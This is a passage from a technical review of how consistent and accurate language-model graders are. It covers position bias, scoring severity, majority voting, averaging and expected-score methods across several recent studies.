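Rao and Callison-Burch provide the most direct evidence that close calls cause verdicts to change. One of their graders, Jev, returns a probability that an answer meets a criterion, and a probability above 0.5 counts as a pass. They ran Jev five times on chemistry answers. The probabilities usually changed slightly, but only about 3% of verdicts ever changed in the two prompt versions for which they give figures. Every verdict that changed was on an item with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

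The language of the text can also matter. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), one grader marked passages in AI-generated stories and sorted them into categories, three times per language. Agreement on the categories was 89% to 91% for Hausa, isiXhosa, Kikuyu and Luo, but only 76% for Xichangana. The grader may be less proficient in Xichangana, or the stories in that language may have been harder to categorize.

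Temperature has a large effect that varies by model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring with 11 graders, attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between runs to sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero.

A model's size and release date are poor guides to how consistently it grades. Haldar and Hockenmaier's most consistent grader was their newest but had fewer parameters than Llama 3.1 70B. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models that run on local hardware, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, returned exactly the same score in repeated runs for 97% and 92% of items. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a far newer commercial model, twice on 82 items, and it gave the same grade both times on only 71 of them, or 87%. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 92%.

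The tasks and settings differed, so these figures don't show that the small models are more consistent than Luna. The term "flip rate" can also mislead when comparing studies, because Ayyagari uses it for the share of pairs of runs that disagree. By that definition, the question-by-question results in *The Coin Flip Judge?* give a flip rate of at least 18% for both graders, not 13% or 14%. Ayyagari's highest rate for direct comparisons was 9.7%.

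### Comparisons with people

Several of these studies compare a grader's consistency with agreement among people. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, graders matched their own most common verdicts 86% of the time, which the paper compares with the 81% agreement among people on MT-Bench. *Toward Cultural Alignment* reports that its grader's consistency was substantially higher than human agreement, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found that their graders agreed with themselves more than people agreed with one another.

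These comparisons favor the machines because they compare agreement between different people, who may have different standards, with one machine grader's agreement with itself. A fair comparison would have the same person grade the same answers again after enough time to forget the first grades. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't include such repeat grades, so their experiments can't show whether language models are more or less self-consistent than human graders.

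## Graders that are consistent and wrong

Qwen 3 8B was the most self-consistent grader that Norman and colleagues tested, and also the least accurate on JudgeBench. Results like this support the view that many graders are already self-consistent enough, and that the errors that matter most for reliable grading are the ones they make every time.

### What a repeat test can't detect

Suppose a grader takes two points off any essay written in the first person, although the rubric has no such rule. A first-person essay that deserves an 8 might score 6, 6, 5, 6 and 6 in five runs. Comparing the runs reveals the one-point variation but not the two-point deduction, because every score includes the deduction. Fifty runs would give a more precise estimate of the essay's average score, which would still be about two points too low.

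To find the deduction, someone has to either change something that a repeat test keeps fixed, for example by rewriting the essay in the third person, or compare the grades with trusted ones from another source. Zhu similarly argues that repeated runs under one prompt measure only the randomness in generating the output, so any statement about the grader itself needs trusted labels or several phrasings of the prompt.

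A grader's errors can be heavily one-sided. In Zhu's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from the answers but overlooked only 0.1% of the points that were there. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu didn't rerun the grader, but errors that cluster on a few items like this would probably recur.

### Swapping the order of the answers

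Norman and colleagues looked for graders with both high self-consistency and strong position bias. They showed each grader every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first-listed answer won. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 for repeated runs and a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. They call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox" and list it among the hypotheses they wrote down in advance, although they had already collected both graders' results by then.

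The bias figures are hard to interpret. When a grader picks the same winner in both orders, each position gets one win, so without ties, only pairs whose verdict changes can move a position's share of wins away from one half. Qwen's verdict changed on 18.9% of pairs, which could move the share by at most 0.095, but its reported bias is 0.192. The most likely explanation is that the calculation includes ties, which would make a grader that often declares a tie look biased even if it favored neither position.

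The share of verdicts that change after a swap doesn't have this problem, but it needs a baseline, because some verdicts would change even without a swap. Norman and colleagues report how often a run's verdict differs from the grader's most common verdict, and two runs in the same order can disagree at most twice that often.

| Grader on MT-Bench | Disagreement between two runs in the same order (upper limit) | Verdicts that change when the answers swap places |
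|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.4% | 18.1% |

Nearly all of Qwen's changes must therefore come from the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed 36.7% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same alpha on MT-Bench (0.958 and 0.959), but GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed more than three times as often after a swap. Random variation alone could explain the changes in Opus's verdicts.

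A grader's average preference for one position can also understate how often order changes the winner. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) sent 493 pairwise requests to Jev, the grader that returns probabilities, a second time without changes and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. Swapping the order within each pair changed the winner on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, Jev tended to favor the statement listed second. In the other study, the changes went both ways and almost canceled out, so the average bias was close to zero even though order changed the winner about as often. The practical effect was small in this case, because the final scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982.

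The direction of the bias varies too. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most graders favored the first answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice on 908 comparisons. It chose the second-listed summary in both orders on 794 of them and the first-listed summary in both orders on only one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second-listed summary in both orders on 273 of the 329 comparisons where order affected its choice, which is another reason to doubt the claim in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that this model favors the first answer. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of only 0.041 for Haiku on MT-Bench, so low bias on one task doesn't guarantee low bias on another.

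Pointwise grading has its own form of position bias, because a rubric has to list its score levels in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared grading each item ten times with the same rubric to grading it ten times with the score levels in rotated order. Both methods average ten scores, so they reduce random noise about equally, and any difference between their results should come from removing bias. Scores from the rotated rubrics correlated detectably better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and detectably worse in none. The gains came from the graders with the strongest position bias.

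### Changes that a grader should notice

A grader can also pass every consistency test if its grades depend too little on the answer. In the extreme case, it gives every essay a 7. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* therefore tests graders both with edits that should change the verdict and with edits that shouldn't.

Seven graders judged whether scientific claims went further than the evidence supported. Some edits to the claims changed only their style or layout. Others made a claim broader, such as by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or more confident, such as by removing a "may". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The graders returned scores, and the researchers chose the cutoffs that turned these scores into verdicts.

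The graders' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The 31.9% depends partly on the cutoffs, which kept verdicts stable after at least 90% of harmless edits. Moving the cutoffs to catch more of the real changes would also make verdicts change after more of the harmless edits. All seven graders responded more often to edits that made a claim broader than to edits that made it more confident, by an average of 12 percentage points.

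Comparing a grader with human labels doesn't always expose this weakness. In the same study, a program that used only surface features of the answers matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. A grader could therefore agree with people fairly often on that benchmark even if its grades depended little on the content.

### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

Essay scores can also be consistently too low or too high. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli measured this kind of error, known as severity. He registered his hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, then had 12 models from four providers score 2,377 student essays.

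Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from four sets in ASAP, a 2012 competition dataset in which two trained raters scored each essay independently. One model became unavailable before the English stage, but otherwise each model scored every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

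The models repeated their scores well. On the Portuguese essays, nine of the 12 reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Their average scores, however, were far apart:

| Grader | Runs needed for a reliability of 0.80 | Average difference from human scores (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | +30 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | −40 | 0.53 |
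| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2 | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | −189 | 0.53 |

The gap between the most lenient and the most severe grader was 219 points, but all 12 graders' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, even though Sonnet's scores averaged 149 points lower. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the correlation, so a developer who chose a grader by correlation alone would miss this difference.

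Averaging Sonnet 4.6's scores over many runs would still leave them about 189 points below the human scores. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help either. For the 11 models that Sunkavalli tested at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7, average severity differed by no more than nine points between the two.

With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays would pass on the human scores but fail on Nova Lite's. Severity matters much less when the essays only need to be ranked, because a constant deduction doesn't change their order.

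Severity is only one of the stable errors. Sonnet 4.6's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 243 points. Removing the average difference of 189 points would still leave an error of about 153, because the grader and the human graders also differ on which essays are better. Calibration against human grades, covered in a later section, can correct an average difference more easily than this kind of disagreement.

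The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference. They come from websites that correct practice essays, which give one set of scores per essay and don't say who the raters were. Without a second rating, nobody can calculate the scores' reliability. Noise in them probably lowers all 12 correlations, but it is unlikely to be the only reason the correlations are low. By the attenuation formula, for noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 1 to an observed correlation of 0.56 when the grader's reliability is 0.9, the human scores would need a reliability of only about 0.35.

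The 219-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B doesn't depend on the human scores, because both models graded the same essays. If the human scores are inaccurate, it could be wrong to call Sonnet 4.6 too severe, but the two models still can't both be right about the average standard of these essays.

The English essays have a better reference. Sunkavalli compared each grader's typical error with the typical difference between the two trained raters, in points on each set's own scale:

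| English essay set | Best grader | Between the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best grader on each set beat the human figure only on set 8, and narrowly. This comparison somewhat favors the machines because it uses the best of 11 graders on each set, chosen after the results were known.

On all four sets, every grader gave lower scores on average than the trained raters. The range of the graders' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two raters' averages differed by 1% or less. A range tends to be wider across 11 graders than between two people, so the standard deviation of severity is a fairer comparison, and it was still 8 to 15 times as large among the graders.

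The best graders were much better at ranking English essays than at marking them. Their scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained rater's scores, depending on the set, while the other rater's scores had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 with the first's. On set 8, the best grader's correlation was higher than the second rater's.

A grader's severity depends on both the model and its prompt. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed how the graders ranked by severity, but rewording the English one changed the ranking considerably. Sunkavalli also limited each output to 100 tokens, which left the graders no room to reason before scoring. Graders that reason first might be more or less severe, and their scores would probably vary more between runs.

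### Nearly identical scores for very weak answers

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Aakash Kumar Tiwari found an even larger gap between consistency and agreement with people. He had the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, answer 100 questions three times each. Nine people rated the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two small open models scored each answer three times using the same rubric.

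| Grader | Identical score in all three runs | Correlation with human ratings | Average error | Average difference from human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | +23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B graded more consistently than the other model but less accurately. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings on factual questions but almost none (0.03) on mathematics. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either model's did with human ratings, so the models probably made some of the same errors.

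These low correlations must come almost entirely from stable disagreement between the models and the people. The models graded very consistently and the averaged human ratings were almost perfectly reliable, so noise could have lowered the correlations only slightly.

Pairs of human raters had an average correlation of 0.967, which is surprisingly high given that Sunkavalli's pairs of trained essay raters reached 0.77 at most. Either the study's answers were unusually easy to rate or the ratings weren't fully independent. The answers were very short, with a median length of 77 characters, and came from a model far weaker than any that developers now need to evaluate. The study clearly shows that a grader can be consistent without being accurate, but its correlations are weak evidence of how well current graders judge current models.

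### When agreement looks like evidence

Shergadwala found unstable justifications behind stable verdicts, which is a reason to doubt the common assumption that repeated agreement is a sign that an answer is right. On questions about word limits, the justifications usually stated a word count, and a text has only one correct count. On the least stable question, the most common count appeared in only 19% of runs, so if the software extracted the counts correctly, at least four in five of them must have been wrong. Since the verdict was stable while the count varied, it can't have depended much on the count.

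Shergadwala suggests that a grader may be defaulting to "Yes" and then producing a reason to match. But he didn't check the verdicts against correct answers, and a wrong count can still lead to the right verdict. He recommends having ordinary code do the counting.

He also found that verdicts on subjective questions, such as whether a text showed empathy, were slightly more stable than verdicts on objective ones. A simple explanation is that almost every text passed the subjective checks, so the extra stability doesn't show that the graders judged empathy more accurately than they applied checkable rules.

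*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used questions with known answers and found that a model's agreement with itself was evidence of correctness, but often weak evidence. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, 265,000 answers in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has difficult four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its most common answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

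GPT-4.1 was the most self-consistent model on GPQA but not the most accurate. In 77% of its results, at least 80% of the 50 answers matched, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its results, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of those cases.

A model's answers can agree and still be wrong because agreement measures only how concentrated the answers are. If a model has an 85% chance of choosing the same wrong option, 50 independent samples will mostly agree. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement in Ding's data this could explain. For each question, they used some participants' results to estimate which wrong answers GPT-4.1 models preferred, then simulated independent votes with those preferences.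 The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers for GPQA and 59% to 78% for AIME. Differences between participants' prompts could account for the rest. With five open models and one fixed procedure, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers.

Some of the agreement in Ding's data also came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common choice was the same answer text in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%.

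Asking another company's model is only a partial check. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered the same 15 of the shared GPQA questions incorrectly, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected by chance. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these.

Ding studied models answering questions rather than grading, so the 48% isn't an estimate of any grader's error rate. But a grader also chooses from a few options and could have the same stable preference for a wrong one. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found a related pattern in a task closer to grading, in which models identify the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. Two GPT-6 graders usually repeated their answers, while GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 often didn't. The GPT-6 graders also agreed with each other much more than with the older pair. One pair tended to place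 the error early, and the other to place it late or report no error. The result of a majority vote among such graders would depend on how many of each kind took part.

### Why consistency still matters

The graders in these results repeat wrong grades, which shows that self-consistency isn't sufficient for accuracy. To show that it is also unnecessary, we would need a grader whose individual grades were accurate but changed from run to run. The minimum error rate calculated earlier rules this out for graders that change their verdicts often, provided each item has only one right verdict.

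Norman and colleagues call repeatability necessary but insufficient, and Shergadwala calls it a "fundamental prerequisite" for automated oversight. Choi and colleagues test graders in two stages. They check consistency first, and only graders that pass are then compared with people. They take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to grade. Zhu objects that a capable grader could fail the first stage just because the texts were too similar in quality.

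The test settings may also have made some of these graders look more consistent than they would be in use. Norman and colleagues and Shergadwala both tested at temperature zero, which can hide an almost even split between two verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A developer who relies on the 95% figure and then uses a reasoning model at temperature 1 could get verdicts that change between runs as well as errors that persist across them.

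Sunkavalli's results are less open to this objection because he used a temperature of 0.7. Even so, a reliability of 0.80 means that the noise has half the standard deviation of the stable differences between essays. That much noise is acceptable for a rough ranking, but it could easily change whether a student close to the pass mark passes.

Whether severity or random variation is the worse problem therefore depends on the grader and its use. Severity is the larger concern for an exam board that wants to use Claude Sonnet 4.6's raw marks. Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of only 0.27 on MT-Bench in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, so random variation is the first thing to fix in that model.

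Inconsistency also makes stable errors harder to find. If Qwen 3 8B changes its verdict when two answers swap places, the order is almost certainly the reason, because the model very rarely changes its verdict when the order stays the same. The same change from MiniMax M2.7 could easily be due to chance.

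## Averaging and voting over repeated grades

A grader's random errors differ from run to run, so they partly cancel when a user runs it several times and combines the grades. Stable errors, such as consistently grading too harshly, remain. Combining runs brings the grade closer to the one the grader would produce over many runs, which helps only when that grade is a good one.

### Four ways to combine runs

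The example essay in the first section received grades of 7, 8, 7, 6 and 8. Their mean is 7.2, and a majority vote ends in a tie between 7 and 8. The median, which is the middle grade when they are in order, is 7. The fourth method, the expected score, weights each possible grade by the probability that the model assigns to it. If the probabilities are 50% for 7, 35% for 8 and 15% for 6, the expected score is 0.5 × 7 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 6, or 7.2.

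The mean uses all the grades, but one unusual grade can move it a long way. If five runs return 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.8 and the median is 1. The median is the better summary if the zero came from a misapplied rule. The median works badly when the grader is evenly split between 0 and 1, because it will then jump between them from one set of five runs to the next. The mean will stay nearer 0.5, although no run returned that score.

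Voting ignores the distance between grades, so it suits labels that have no order, such as "first answer", "second answer" and "tie".

### Why averaging raises reliability

An earlier section used the Spearman–Brown formula to convert the reliability of one run into the reliability of an average. The formula follows from treating each score as a stable part plus noise:

1. The stable part is the same in every run, so averaging *k* runs doesn't change it.
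2. If the noise in different runs is unrelated, the variances of the *k* noise terms add up to *k* times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², so the average has 1/*k* of the noise variance of a single run.
3. Choose units in which the scores from one run have a total variance of 1. The variance of the stable part is then *ρ*, the reliability of one run, and the variance of the noise is 1 − *ρ*. Reliability is stable variance divided by total variance, so for the average it is:

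*ρ* ÷ (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*) = *kρ* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could plan an asteroid-mining mission. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each plan against 26 true-or-false criteria that experts had written. It graded 20 plans five times each. The reliability was 0.748 for one run and 0.937 for the mean of five. The formula also gives 0.937 for the mean, from 5 × 0.748 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.748). Applied to the ends of the confidence interval for one run, 0.59 and 0.87, it gives the reported ends for the mean, 0.88 and 0.97.

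Both coefficients are calculated from the same variance estimates, so they have to satisfy the formula. Their agreement with it therefore doesn't test whether the noise in different runs is unrelated. Testing that would mean comparing the mean of five runs with the mean of another five from a different day.

Del Campo and colleagues then used single runs for their main results. They had 100 plans from each model and wanted only each model's average, so most of the noise canceled across plans. Single runs are reasonable for comparing models this way, but not for deciding whether a particular plan is good enough. More runs also wouldn't have removed differences in severity between graders. On the same ten plans written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 15.9 out of 26 and GPT-5 gave 10.8.

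Rearranging the formula gives the number of runs needed for a target reliability *R*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *ρ*) ÷ (*ρ*(1 − *R*))

GPT-4o-mini's scores in *The Coin Flip Judge?* have a single-run reliability of 0.575. Averaging 3 runs raises it to 0.80, and averaging 7 raises it to 0.90. Averaging also raises the highest correlation the grader can be expected to have with a human reference. With a reference reliability of 0.80, that maximum is 0.68 for one run and 0.83 for the mean of five. It cannot exceed 0.89 with any number of runs, because the noise in the human scores remains.

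### Back to the pass mark

The standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four runs and halving it again takes sixteen. In the earlier example, an answer averaged 7.3 over many runs, the pass mark was 7, and single scores had a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging four runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.3. This puts the pass mark one standard deviation below the answer's long-run average and lowers the chance of failing from 31% to about 16%.

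| Runs averaged | Standard deviation | Chance that the answer fails | Chance that two decisions conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 31% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 16% | 27% |
| 9 | 0.20 | 7% | 12% |
| 16 | 0.15 | 2% | 4% |

An answer whose long-run average is exactly the pass mark of 7 still fails half the time, however many runs the user averages. Averaging makes wrong failures more frequent if the grader is too severe. If an answer deserves a 7.3 but the grader's long-run average for it is 6.7, it wrongly fails in 69% of single runs and 84% of four-run averages.

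These figures again assume that the grader can return fractions of a point. The earlier whole-number grader gave the answer a 6 in 7.5% of runs, a 7 in 55% and an 8 in 37.5%. The mean of four such runs falls below 7 about 7.6% of the time, so averaging them gains nothing over a single run. One 6 and three 7s average 6.75, which is enough to fail the answer. The median of three runs falls below 7 only about 1.6% of the time, because at least two of the runs must return a 6. Rounding the mean to a whole grade would also help the answer pass, but it lowers the pass mark to 6.5, so an answer that averages 6.7 would usually pass too.

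### Scores from the model's own probabilities

Averaging many runs can be an expensive way to estimate something that the model has already computed. Just before it writes the grade, the model has a probability for every grade on the scale, and some services return these probabilities with the output. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed using them to calculate an expected score:

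score = Σ *p*(*s*ᵢ) × *s*ᵢ

where *p*(*s*ᵢ) is the probability of grade *s*ᵢ. They had noticed two problems when models scored texts from 1 to 5. One grade, such as 3, often dominated, so the scores hardly varied. The models also usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

Suppose the most probable grade for each of two essays is 7, at 50%. The first essay has a 35% chance of an 8 and a 15% chance of a 6, while the second has a 15% chance of an 8 and a 35% chance of a 6. A grader that always returns the most probable grade gives both essays a 7, but their expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8.

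GPT-4 didn't supply token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 runs at temperature 1, which amounts to taking the mean of 20 grades. On SummEval, expected scores raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4 and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5. On Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, GPT-4 did worse with expected scores (0.418) than without them (0.446). Liu and colleagues' explanation is that ties among whole-number scores inflate tau.

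Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean of a judge's grade distribution consistently did better than the most probable grade. Using the median or a rounded mean can reintroduce ties, since both usually return whole grades.

When a grader writes an explanation before its grade, the grade probabilities from a single call depend on that explanation. In the earlier example of the borderline essay, the expected score was 7.5 when the explanation opened with a strength and 6.9 when it opened with a weakness. A single call gives one of these scores rather than the long-run average of 7.2. After a long explanation, nearly all the probability may be on one grade, and the expected score then adds almost nothing to the grade itself. A grader that reasons about each answer therefore has to be run several times. G-EVAL largely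 avoided this problem because its graders returned only scores. The model wrote the evaluation steps beforehand, and they were included in the prompt for every text.

### How much of the gain comes from broken ties

The mean of several runs also breaks ties. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) shows how much this can matter in an experiment on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The grader scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, at temperature 1 and with reasoning turned off. It was right only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three, so any tie for first place counted as a mistake.

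GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of questions with one run per answer and on 81.5% with the mean of eight runs, which cost about five times as much. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If nothing else changed, averaging broke ties on 15.9% of questions and was right on about 62% of those (9.8/15.9). Choosing at random between two tied answers would be right half the time, provided one of the two was correct. Much of the improvement therefore comes from counting ties as mistakes, and a user who already had a sensible way to break ties would gain less.

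The smaller models gained more. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose 14.4 points to 79.2%, and GPT-5.4 nano's rose 19.1 points to 71.4%. Eight runs of nano were about as accurate as one run of the full model. For all three models, most of the gain came from the first three runs.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Votes need a different calculation. Suppose a grader has a probability *p* of being right on an item in each run, and that the runs are independent. A majority of three is right if all three runs are right, with probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The total is:

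*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If the grader is right 80% of the time on an item, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. More runs push both figures further in the same direction, assuming that there are only two possible verdicts:

| One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
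| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

Voting favors the verdict the grader gives most often, right or wrong. If the grader is usually right on some items and usually wrong on others, accuracy can therefore rise with the number of runs and then fall. Suppose a grader is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. One run is right on 70% of items, a majority vote of three runs on 76%, and a majority vote of 11 on 80%. With hundreds of runs, the vote is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so accuracy falls toward 75%.

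Haldar and Hockenmaier measured the effect of voting over three runs on SummaC. The last column below shows the formula's result if each model had the same chance of being right on every summary.

| Model | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 3 if all summaries were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

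The vote helped all three models, and for DeepSeek and Qwen it beat even the best of the three single runs, so the gain didn't come only from avoiding an unlucky run. But the gain was much smaller than the formula predicts for identical summaries. Qwen gained 1.2 points instead of 9.6. It must have repeated most of its mistakes, and a vote can't fix those. Qwen was also the most self-consistent of the three, so it had the fewest random errors to remove.

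A majority vote loses information when the grader can declare a tie. If nine runs give four votes to the first answer, none to the second and five to a tie, the most common verdict is a tie, although every run that picked a winner picked the same one. If four runs pick each answer and one declares a tie, there is also no winner, but this time because the runs disagree about which answer is better. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that a plain majority vote is inconsistent when ties are possible. Their method also has the model reason and rate several times independently, but it combines the ratings using both the margin between the two answers and how often the grader chose a winner.

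*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes training a grader so that its probabilities for the different judgments match the distribution of human ratings, which would leave the spread in place. The main training objective is to minimize the KL divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are. For the earlier essay that some raters gave a 9 and others a 5, such a grader should ideally return each grade about half the time. Its low self-consistency would be deliberate, and averaging its runs would hide the disagreement it was trained to reproduce.

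### How many runs a verdict takes

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which has 50 runs for each comparison, Yagubyan simulated smaller votes by repeatedly drawing a few of the runs at random and checking whether their majority matched the verdict of all 50.

| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

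A single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time. If every question had the average flip rate of 13.6% and only two possible verdicts, a majority of three runs would match about 95% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs because the flips were concentrated on some of the questions, where a few extra runs do little to make the majority verdict more stable. If the grader gives one verdict 55% of the time on a question, it would need about 270 runs for the majority to be that verdict 95% of the time.

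This simulation compares each vote with the grader's own 50-run verdict, which may itself be wrong. Yagubyan describes votes that differ from that verdict as "incorrect" outcomes and reports that about 5% still differ with 11 runs. The study has no human labels or answer key to check whether the 50-run verdict is right. If GPT-4o-mini consistently prefers its own answers, as the results suggest, a vote over 11 runs will usually reproduce that preference.

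### When more runs don't settle the order

Some differences between essays are too small to detect reliably with any realistic number of runs. If two essays' long-run averages differ by 0.1 points and the grader's repeated scores for each essay have a standard deviation of 0.6, a user would have to average about 195 runs of each essay to rank them correctly 95% of the time. If the difference were half as large, the user would need four times as many runs.

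Zhu and Zhang found an extreme case in the partly finished arithmetic solutions, whose probabilities of being correct were often nearly equal. They simulated replacing each probability with the share of "correct" verdicts in 8 to 500 separate calls. Increasing the number of calls from 8 to 500 made the sampling error seven times smaller. But even with 500 calls per measurement, or 748,000 in all, the median correlation between the original ranking and its repeat was only 0.57. None of the 500 simulated attempts reached their standard of 0.90 at any number of calls they tried.

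Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't widen the gaps between the candidates. Some candidates had exactly equal probabilities, so no number of calls can rank them meaningfully. The simulation treated the measured probabilities as the true ones and covered only this set of solutions, so it doesn't show that heavy sampling fails in general.

Zhu and Zhang got a much better result for their other task, in which the model ranked ten candidates in a single call. They simulated combining several rankings with a Borda count, which gives each candidate points for its place in each ranking and orders the candidates by their totals. Two single rankings matched exactly about 80% of the time. Two combined rankings matched 94% of the time with three runs each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. Most of the original changes were small movements within an otherwise stable order, so averaging could recover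 that order. A short pilot can show whether there is a stable order to recover, by comparing the typical gap between items with the typical change between runs.

### Stopping early on clear items

In a majority vote of five runs, grading can stop once three runs agree, because the other two can't change the result. This gives the same verdict with fewer calls. On a pass/fail item, it takes 3.2 runs on average if the grader gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, and 4.1 if it does so 55% of the time.

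*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this idea to a task where mistakes are dangerous. The system takes more samples when a case is difficult and fewer when the early ones agree. Similar methods usually force a choice when they run out of samples, but this one passes the case to a more specialized reviewer. A split vote is useful here because it shows that the grader can't settle the case, even if it doesn't indicate the right answer.

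For numerical scores, the number of runs should depend on how much an item's scores vary. The variance of an average is the variance of one score divided by the number of runs, so an essay whose scores have twice the standard deviation of another's needs four times as many runs for the same precision. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses this principle to divide a fixed number of runs among items in a way that minimizes the largest error in any item's average. Users rarely know the variances beforehand, so one version of the method works without them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests a simpler procedure, which is to run every comparison 5 to 10 times and then run the ambiguous ones 20 to 50 times.

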